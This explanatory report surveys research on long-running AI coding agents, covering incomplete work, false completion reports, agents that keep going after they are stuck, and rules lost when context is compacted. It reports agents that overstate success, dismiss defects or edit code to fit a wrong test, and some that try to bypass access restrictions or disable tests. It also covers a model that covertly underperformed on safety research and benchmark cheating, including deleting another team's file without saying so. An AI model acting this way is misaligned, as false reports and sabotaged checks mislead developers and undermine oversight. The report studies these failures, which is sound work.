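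Some agents found evidence of a defect and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required zero, accepted this because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with two arguments of an email command in the wrong order, then changed the program to match the test, although a document in its workspace showed the correct order. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many failures each of these patterns accounts for.

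### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the work that the company's own researchers give them, rather than tasks chosen in advance for a benchmark. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

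The type of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents monitoring training runs for problems succeeded without help 79% of the time, but agents writing code to run finished models and serve them to users did so only 25% of the time. The gap may exist because serving code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, while monitoring a training run mostly requires noticing when something goes wrong. The percentages alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

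Researchers choose what to delegate, and those choices could raise the average success rate even if agents never improved. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code. If researchers at first delegated only serving code, and later made monitoring 39% of what they delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%. There is no sign that the mix changed that much, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign. If researchers instead respond to better agents by giving them harder work of the same length, the average understates the improvement.

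An agent that fails more than half of such tasks can still be valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time is weak evidence of quality, but these researchers evidently find partly finished work useful.

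### What is left over

The developer in the web application example would probably also expect readable code, tests for the new version and up-to-date documentation, without asking for them in the first message. Automated tests rarely cover these requirements.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured the difference on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran tests, hidden from the agent, that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The agent's code passed 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the results and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial extra work.

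Four of the 15 passed all the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other code quality problems. One still had a fault in its core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do a whole task. The estimate is rough, partly because METR's staff had not written the original solutions. These two projects also have higher standards than most.

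Four successes by a model from early 2025 are too few to show how common the problem is. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The changes came from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the figure accounts for maintainers' disagreements with each other and inconsistency in their own judgments. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* adds that four experienced developers reviewed 296 changes, and that many of the rejected ones had failed to fix the underlying problem, so what was missing was often more than polish.

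The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers made the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Grading covers correctness, the quality of the agent's tests, style, the project's own standards, and whether the agent kept to the requested change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the method as combining hidden tests with a list of criteria written by maintainers.

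Agents also have trouble getting parts that work separately to work together. Agents in Multi-step SWE did worst on version upgrades, where every new feature has to work with everything the agent has already built. Another weak point is work without quick feedback, such as choosing a research direction. The Rundown AI reports that researchers at OpenAI criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

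The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects worth a total of $144,000. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Less than a year earlier, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. Some of the increase may have come from the harnesses, which the Center improved at the same time.

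In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and the Center does not consider the result acceptable as finished work. A jeweller could not use it, although an evaluator who counted the requested files might call the project complete.

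Agents did about as well on the projects that had taken professionals a long time as on the shorter ones, or even slightly better. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's finding that success rates fall as software tasks get longer therefore does not apply to freelance work in general.

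### Competing explanations

Training may teach agents to do the parts of a task that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, documentation and readable code earn no reward if the scoring program ignores them. METR suggested in 2025 that models might therefore do better on work that a program can check. Its comparison fits this idea, since the agent often got the main function right and neglected the rest.

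But programs could check every requirement in Multi-step SWE, and the best model still failed 43% of the steps. Training could account for some of those failures too, if models have learned to stop once the tests they can see have passed. Testing this would require training otherwise similar models with different rewards and comparing how they finish their work, which none of these studies did.

If the rewards are the problem, developers might use a language model to judge the qualities that ordinary tests miss. METR expected the gap to be less of a lasting barrier if such judges worked well. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On newer models it was far too generous, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the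 models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge that never opened the 3D file would not notice the fake, and if it were used in training, it would reward the model for producing one.

Incomplete instructions cause some failures. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 review of SWE-bench tasks, in which reviewers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another popular benchmark, are broken, which means an agent can do everything their instructions require and still fail.

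Zeng and colleagues designed Multi-step SWE to avoid this. Each step comes with a specification or a similar source, and wherever possible they derived the tests from that source. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and each step has a working reference solution. Some ambiguities may remain, but they are unlikely to explain why the best result was only 18.5%. For instance, the agent that reversed the email command had access to the right answer.

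An agent may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the reason for a strange-looking function. METR tried to rule this out by choosing projects with extensive documentation and public discussions, and by checking that the task descriptions needed no private information. The agent could have learned from neighbouring files that these projects expect tests and documentation. Missing knowledge probably matters more inside companies. It might be one reason OpenAI's agents do badly on serving code, but the company's success rates do not separate its effect from that of difficult work. Giving agents the same tasks with and without notes from an experienced colleague would test this directly.

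Some failures come from a lack of ability. That is the obvious explanation for the music transcription, and a likely one for many of the 38 Multi-step SWE tasks that no model solved in 36 runs. Lack of ability explains other results less well. Gemini 4 Argon solved the whole task in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once, so on many of these tasks it could do the entire job but usually did not. The model, its training and the instructions were the same each time, but the agent's actions varied from run to run, including how it checked its work.

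METR used a basic harness in its 2025 study and suggested that instructions written for each project, with good examples, could help agents leave less work unfinished. In its 2026 study, the agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a reviewer's comments, so METR does not interpret the rejections as a fundamental limit. Many of the individual faults are easy to fix once someone points them out, although every result that METR examined in 2025 had at least three kinds of fault.

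A larger budget is unlikely to help much by itself if agents stop long before spending the one they have. Most models in Multi-step SWE already ran at the highest reasoning setting available, and most of their failed steps ended with time to spare. On the Remote Labor Index, agents had up to 24 hours for each project and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, which opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back until it finds nothing more to correct or the money runs out. The Center says the critic improved the results and made additional spending more useful, but gives no figure for the improvement. Even with the critic, Fable 5 fell short of the professional on about 84% of the projects. A critic can only send work back for faults it notices, and the automated judge's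 mistakes suggest that language models still miss many faults.

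## When agents report work as finished that is not

A false completion report can arise in three ways. Suppose the payments page of the migrated web application does not work, but the agent reports that all ten parts do. The agent may never have tried a payment. It may have tried one only with a simulated payment provider that accepts every payment. Or it may have seen a real payment fail, decided that the failure did not matter, and left it out of the report.

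The developer reads the same sentence in all three cases, but the agent's log differs. It contains no test if the agent never tested payments, and it shows the failure if the agent dismissed one. The test with the stand-in is the hardest to catch, because the log shows a real test that passed and the reader has to know what that test leaves out.

All three happen in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix missing database tables. It added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine was discarding every command that should have created a table. Another agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a simple substitute for the real program, and reported that the plugin should start normally. The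 plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. In a failed Python migration in Multi-step SWE, the agent's own type checker, a tool that finds mismatched kinds of data, flagged 11 methods, which the agent judged acceptable.

When an agent honestly reports that the payments part is unfinished, the developer knows where to look. After a false report, the developer has to check all ten parts to find the fault, and may build further work on it if they skip the check. Yang, He and colleagues point out that nobody may recheck a false claim once it has passed review, because whoever continues the work will read the report rather than retrace the agent's actions.

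### How much a completion report is worth

A completion report is informative only if agents write it more often after success than after failure. Zeng and colleagues measured both rates in Multi-step SWE. They sampled 2,157 steps and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the agent's last messages, without telling it which model had written them or whether the step had passed. When they repeated the classification for about 200 steps, the labels matched 94.5% of the time.

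Agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, such a clean report multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{0.73}{0.52}\times\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})}.$$

Someone who gives a step a 50% chance of having passed should therefore raise that estimate to only about 58% after a clean report. In Multi-step SWE, agents passed 35% of all steps. A clean report raised the chance to 43%, so the step had still more likely failed than passed. The chance was about 23% when the agent named a problem, blamed the time limit or wrote no final report.

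If an agent is as likely to have succeeded as failed, its claim of completion justifies 95% confidence only if the agent is 19 times as likely to make that claim after a success as after a failure. Agents that claim completion after 73% of their successes would have to claim it after fewer than 4% of their failures.

Reports from some models are worth more than others. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the published failure rates.

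| Model | Share of all steps that failed | Share that failed after a clean report | Chance of success after a clean report, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 57% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 58% |

Opus 5.5 named specific gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%. No other model did so in more than 37%. Even so, about one in four of Opus 5.5's clean reports was for a step that had failed.

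Some of these reports were probably reasonable mistakes. In the speed tasks, the required speed is part of a hidden verifier, so an agent whose code was correct but too slow may not have known it had missed the target. This matters when judging the agent's honesty, but anyone relying on the step has the same problem either way.

### Unsupported claims in everyday work

Multi-step SWE compares agents' reports with hidden tests, which users rarely have. Yang, He and colleagues compared reports with the agent's own log. They used SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers on public projects agreed to share. They began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reports, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. That left 395 claims, and the logs contained enough evidence to classify 339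 of them.

Agents overstated the success of their work in 69.3% of these claims. In 13.3% they misreported an action, a number or the result of a check, in 12.4% they gave a faulty technical explanation, and in 8.3% they attributed real evidence to the wrong thing, such as a newer version of the program than the one tested. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

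The overstated successes took three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent reported that the work was complete although a required part was missing. In 71, the program did not work under some condition the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one, as with the plugin and its mock client.

One agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request had not changed, because the agent had uploaded the code to the project's main repository and the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

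Clearing up a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 turns and 5.6 minutes. In all these cases, the user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it. Unnoticed misstatements may be of different kinds.

Yang, He and colleagues estimated how common unsupported claims are by checking one report from each session in a separate random sample from SWE-chat. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. Some of these claims were minor, such as a wrong count of files, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the work was unfinished. The true share of reports with such claims may also be higher, because the annotators left a claim unresolved when the log lacked the evidence to judge it. The developers in SWE-chat are early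 adopters working in public, and nobody has repeated the count inside companies.

The same researchers built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra and the categories above to check each claim in a report against the log. In a test on 2,356 claims from the random sample, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one case, only FaithDetector caught that an agent had reported a list with "infinite scroll" when the code had a "Load more" button.

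These rates imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of those that FaithDetector did not flag. A check of this kind is therefore much more reliable than the agent's own assurance, at least when a complete log exists. But FaithDetector compares the report with the log, not with the requirements. If an agent misreads a specification, tests its work against that misreading and accurately reports that the tests passed, the report is faithful even though the work is wrong.

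### Evidence that agents do not act on

An agent that cannot finish a job without outside help should stop and explain why. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced one of twelve kinds of fault into the environment. Some faults disappeared on a retry, and some prevented only testing. Six of the twelve kinds blocked the repair until somebody outside fixed them, for example by making the source files writable again.

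For each lasting fault, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must observe to know that it is stuck. With write-protected files, the agent must have had an edit refused and then either checked who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. The researchers can then distinguish agents that give up too soon from agents that carry on after seeing this evidence.

Eight models made 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. When the fault needed outside help, agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs used all 80 steps, although the agents could have stopped at any time and marked their work as unverified. In about 4% of the runs, they tried something improper, such as getting around an access restriction or disabling a test. Every detected attempt came after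 the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with improper attempts fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The share of final reports that named the fault and cited something the agent had observed rose by 38 percentage points. The agents found the evidence about equally often with and without the tool, so the tool changed what they did with the evidence.

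Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed over only a fifth of the blocked tasks, so the researchers added a monitor to its harness that detected a telltale series of failures and then reminded the model to review what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, the handover rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script repaired the environment after each accepted handover, and the share of blocked tasks that the agent solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

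Easier handovers also led some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, the agent handed over a fault that would have disappeared after two failed calls. A language model acting as judge found that almost all the handover notes named the fault and the help needed, but 36% did not fully describe the agent's progress, such as which changes it had made and tested. Whoever takes over needs that information to avoid repeating the work.

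The models in this experiment, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are older than most of those in Multi-step SWE. Newer models may stop sooner when stuck.

### Carrying on after the solution is right

Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep working after they have reached a correct solution. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. They used five models, two harnesses and three sets of SWE-bench tasks, most of which ask for a fix to an existing program. Of the runs that reached a correct solution at some point, 38–82% did so with the first edit to the program, depending on the model and the tasks.

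In successful runs, the agents kept working after they first had a correct version. The median share of steps taken after that point was between 35% and 60% in the main experiments. It was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna, two recent commercial models. Roughly half to two-thirds of these extra steps were tests and other checks. In 1–8% of the runs that had reached a correct solution, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

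This looks more wasteful in hindsight than it was, because the agents could not see the official tests. Yang, Xue and colleagues therefore replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified to study what agents do after their own tests first pass (*Done, But Still Working*, 2026).

In a simple harness, the main model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, ran another 18 commands after its first passing test. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of the runs the agent then submitted the code it already had. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, work after the first passing test made up 66% of the cost, but it corrected 24 wrong solutions and broke 3 correct ones.

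If the harness stopped the agent once the same code had passed its tests twice, it would cut the cost by 23% in the simple harness and lower the share of solved tasks by an estimated 1 percentage point. In SWE-agent, the same rule would cut the cost by 54% and lower the share of solved tasks by 2.8 points. The researchers had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss, and they could not rule out a larger one even in the simple harness.

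### Why agents misjudge their own progress

Agents stop too early on some tasks and too late on others, perhaps because they rely on their own tests in both cases. In Multi-step SWE, they often stopped after passing tests that covered only part of the work. On the smaller SWE-bench tasks, they kept testing solutions that were already correct. The tasks and most of the models differ between these studies, so this explanation is tentative.

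An agent has good reason to doubt a passing test. In the runs that Yang, Xue and colleagues studied, the solution was wrong about 30% of the time when the agent's own test passed. Running the same test again on the same code doesn't lower that figure, unless the test's results vary between runs. A new check that passes every correct solution and catches half of the wrong ones would lower it to about 18%.

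However, the same agent rarely corrected the error when it kept working. In the simple harness, Qwen3.6-27B's tests passed on a wrong solution in 25–34% of the runs with a passing test, but only 2–6% of those runs later went from a wrong solution to a correct one.

Asking the agent whether it had finished did not help. When a test first passed, the researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B whether to submit its work. It agreed in 6–7% of 439 cases, although its solution was already correct in 61–72% of the cases where it continued. In most cases it requested another check instead of answering, so its replies may reflect habit more than considered judgment.

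The researchers also tried using the same model as an outside judge, in a fresh context with only the task, the current code and the output of the passing test. The judge called for more work on 160 of 272 solutions that were already correct. Stopping when it first approved the work saved 14% of the cost, while the rule of two passing tests saved 21% on the same runs with the same small loss in solved tasks.

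The judge assessed the work afresh but with little evidence. A single passing test still left a substantial chance that the solution was wrong, so a cautious verdict was understandable. The rule was also based on the agent having retested the code without changing it. Because the judge was the same model as the agent, it might also misread a task in the same way.

The judge for the Remote Labor Index made the opposite error and accepted far too many projects. FaithDetector probably does better partly because it uses a stronger model and has the complete log, but its task is also easier. It only checks whether the log supports a claim, while a stopping judge has to determine whether the work is correct.

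Training changed the agent's behaviour more than asking did. Yang, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off once the same code had passed its tests twice. On new tasks the model then stopped by itself, which reduced cost by 30% and lowered the share of solved tasks by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. But the rule it had learned to imitate also stops on wrong solutions whenever their tests pass twice.

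### Undisclosed underperformance and cheating

Underperformance is not always a simple mistake. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

An agent can also cheat to pass a check, in which case its report that the check passed is true but doesn't show that the work is finished. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios.

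*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

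OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, at 8.0%. The rates depend on the chosen scenarios, so they do not predict how often an agent will cheat on a particular job. But the two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, so a user who trusts one model's reports should not assume that another model from the same company is equally reliable.

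## How information is lost within and between sessions

Context loss occurs when an agent no longer has, or no longer uses, information it still needs. This can happen in three ways. The harness may cut the information from the context window or start a new session without it. The information may still be in the window, but the model has stopped using it. Or the harness may replace the information with a summary that omits it or changes its meaning. A larger window delays the cuts and summaries, but it also gives the model more text in which to overlook things.

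### One rule over two days

In the web application migration, the developer's first message told the agent not to change the database schema. By Monday afternoon, that message is still in the context window, followed by several hundred tool results. The model receives the rule at every step but may still propose a new column, because the code it is working on makes one seem natural.

On Monday night the context window fills, and the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far. The model may leave out the rule "do not change the schema" or weaken it to "schema unchanged so far", which describes the work but no longer prohibits changes. When the window fills again, the model summarises the first summary along with the newer work, so it cannot restore a rule that the first summary left out.

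Suppose instead that the developer closes the session on Monday evening and opens a new one on Tuesday. If the agent's notes list only the finished parts, it can continue the work, but nothing in them prompts it to search Monday's log for the rule. It may then do something the rule forbids.

The agent can work out which parts are finished much more easily than it can recover the rule. It can run the application and see that search works and payments do not, but nothing in the code shows that the accounting department reads the same tables.

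### Information in the window that the model does not use

Models tend to reason less well as their input gets longer, which researchers call context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines the effective context window as the length beyond which the decline is no longer acceptable. This length is often much shorter than the official limit, which is a reason for harnesses to compact the context before reaching that limit.

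*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks. Their success rate fell below 10% when the same tasks were placed inside a longer interaction history, even though the necessary information was still in the context window. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the objective or got stuck repeating themselves, and less often because they couldn't find a particular fact.

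Those agents have been running for a long time, and a long history changes several things at once. Serval (2026) used a much simpler task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* to see which abilities suffer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed, add two numbers, and flag any code it had seen before. The input never exceeded about 24,400 tokens, well within the model's context window of 41,000.

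In 20 runs of 400 steps, the model never miscounted. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, even though the previous count was always in its most recent answer and its addition did not get measurably worse.

Serval then altered one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. But reminders can also cause mistakes. When Serval repeated the full rules of the task before each record, the model made errors in recognising repeated codes within the first 25 steps of every run.

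Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the models that now run for days, so these rates don't apply to them. Context rot only partly explains why long runs fail, since in Mittal's experiment the number of dependent steps mattered more than the amount of text.

### Ways to carry information over

Most coding agents rely on a summary written by the model. Tirmazi and colleagues traced how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the token count reaches a threshold somewhat below the context window's limit, the harness sends the model the whole conversation with a fixed instruction to summarise it. After this compaction, Codex shows the user a warning that long conversations and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

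Selective deletion removes old text without rewriting the rest. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that works backwards through the history. It keeps the latest exchange and the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output, and replaces older output with a short placeholder. It also keeps the name and arguments of each tool call, so the model still has a record of the files it read and can read them again. The developer's messages stay too, which protects the schema rule for a while. But the remaining text eventually fills the context window, so harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode combine deletion with summaries.

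Notes in files can outlast the session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness in which the agent spends the first session mostly preparing for later ones. It writes a script that sets up the working environment, starts a progress log, and saves a first version of the project in version control. In later sessions, the agent can read the log instead of guessing what happened. Anthropic had seen agents try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. It had also seen agents in later sessions look at the existing progress and declare the whole project finished. A list of the ten parts that showed payments as still open would guard against that second mistake, but it would preserve the schema rule only if someone wrote the rule there.

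A memory store keeps notes even longer, across separate tasks, and the harness or the agent looks up entries when they seem relevant. Anthropic's introduction to *The components of agent memory* describes a process called "dreaming" that reorganises the memory and corrects mistakes in it. Memory needs some upkeep of this kind because a stored rule about the schema could keep restricting agents long after the accounting department has moved to another system. Extra notes don't always improve results. In Khanal and colleagues' second harness, they lowered scores or made no difference.

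The most drastic method is to end the conversation and start a fresh agent with a handoff document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* discusses this method and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached the limit of its context window, which some people call "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not stop this, because the same agent continued from a shortened history. A fresh agent starts with a nearly empty window, but it has only the information in the document, and the handoff takes extra time and tokens.

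When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit had disappeared and the resets added overhead without helping. Developers therefore have to retest these methods with each new model.

### Writing the summary before the question

Each of these methods selects what to keep, or at least what to keep in view, before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues state this problem mathematically. A compaction method $C$ converts a history $X$ into a summary $m = C(X)$ of at most $B$ bits. The model then receives a question $q$ and must answer it using only $m$ and $q$.

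Computer scientists have long studied the same problem as one-way communication. Alice knows $X$ and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question about $X$ and can't ask Alice anything. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for a given error rate, the shortest summary is exactly as long as the shortest message Alice could send. Known limits on such messages therefore apply to every way of summarising, however good the model is.

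Suppose that a history contains 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and that the later question concerns one of them at random. The summary may contain 100 bits. If it records 100 facts exactly and the model guesses the rest, the answer is wrong 45% of the time. A cleverer code can spread the 100 bits over all the facts, but a standard result in information theory says that its error rate $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

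$$1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{B}{n} = \frac{100}{1000}.$$

The smallest such $\varepsilon$ is about 32%. Even a perfect summariser would be wrong almost a third of the time.

Real histories are easier to compact than this because much of the text is repetitive, some questions are predictable, and an agent can often look things up in files, which Bob cannot do. But deployed systems can fall well short of the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space. A coding agent would do better to save a list like that to a file.

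A harness could avoid the problem by keeping the full history and writing a new summary for each question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that each summary would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes if Claude Fable 5 condensed 800,000 tokens to 100,000.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Salle and colleagues found that compaction had surprisingly little effect on task scores. Their agents spent hours reproducing research papers, rebuilding command-line programs from their documentation and behaviour, or training small language models. The researchers set the harness to compact at different thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest.

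The setting made no measurable difference for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted, so its results provide little evidence of the setting's effect.

No other method consistently beat plain self-summary, and a method that suits one model may fail with another. Saving the complete history to a file the agent could consult made little difference to the two models with large context windows and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers from 0.38 to about 0.24. Summaries by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked well enough for Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43.

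A month later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported large losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They then interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent finish. The agent completed 68.5% of the tasks with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 56.7% on average across all twelve.

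| | Salle and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Early against late compaction | After compaction, on tasks always solved before |
| History at compaction | 160,000–380,000 tokens | Averages from 2,300 to 90,000 tokens |
| Length of summary | Left to the model | 10% of the history |
| Original task text | Only what the summary repeats | Kept word for word |
| Limit on the work | 6 to 10 hours per run | As many further actions as the original run took |

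The last row probably explains much of the disagreement. An agent that has forgotten a result can usually obtain it again if it has enough time, and Salle and colleagues gave their agents hours. In CompAct-Bench, an agent that repeated a few searches could run out of actions, and more than 90% of the failed runs did. Chen and colleagues selected the tasks using runs without this limit, so the limit itself may account for some of the drop from 100%. The summaries were also far shorter than a harness would normally require. A tenth of an early coding history was only about 230 tokens.

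But Salle and colleagues could easily have missed small losses from compaction, so their results do not show that it is harmless. They mostly compared many compactions with a few, left out runs that produced no valid submission, and based their main scores on only three research papers and two programs, with two runs per setting.

The kind of task also matters. In CompAct-Bench, success on coding tasks rose from 64% after an early interruption to 86% after a late one, while success on web research tasks fell from 53% to 35%. This is because most of the fix is already in the files by the last quarter of a coding task, while everything an agent has learned in a research task is in the conversation. Chen and colleagues also restarted agents at that point with no summary or history, and the agents still solved 72% of the coding tasks but only 7% of the research tasks.

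All three benchmarks in the other study involve work that accumulates on disk, which is why Salle and colleagues call them compaction-friendly. The reassuring result from these benchmarks therefore applies mainly to such work. An agent that compares suppliers or gathers evidence for a report can lose more information, unless it writes down its findings as it goes.

### Rules are easier to lose than facts

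An agent can also score highly on a task even when its summaries have lost an instruction. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues checked each summary for these rules. Although the summarising prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

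Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4.6 also compacted its context least often, so the later summaries came mostly from models that omitted more rules. This may explain some of the increase in omissions over a run.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. Developers had given 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the context, and the summaries kept 81% of them. The model omitted only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which doesn't include the schema rule.

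How often rules survive depends heavily on the set-up. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier study, mostly of open models with smaller context windows, in which rules such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived only about 17% of the time.

An agent that loses a rule will not necessarily break it. In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot explain why they began. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) directly tested whether losing a rule leads agents to break it, using seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Each scenario began with a rule, followed by a long stretch of routine work and then a request that would break the rule.

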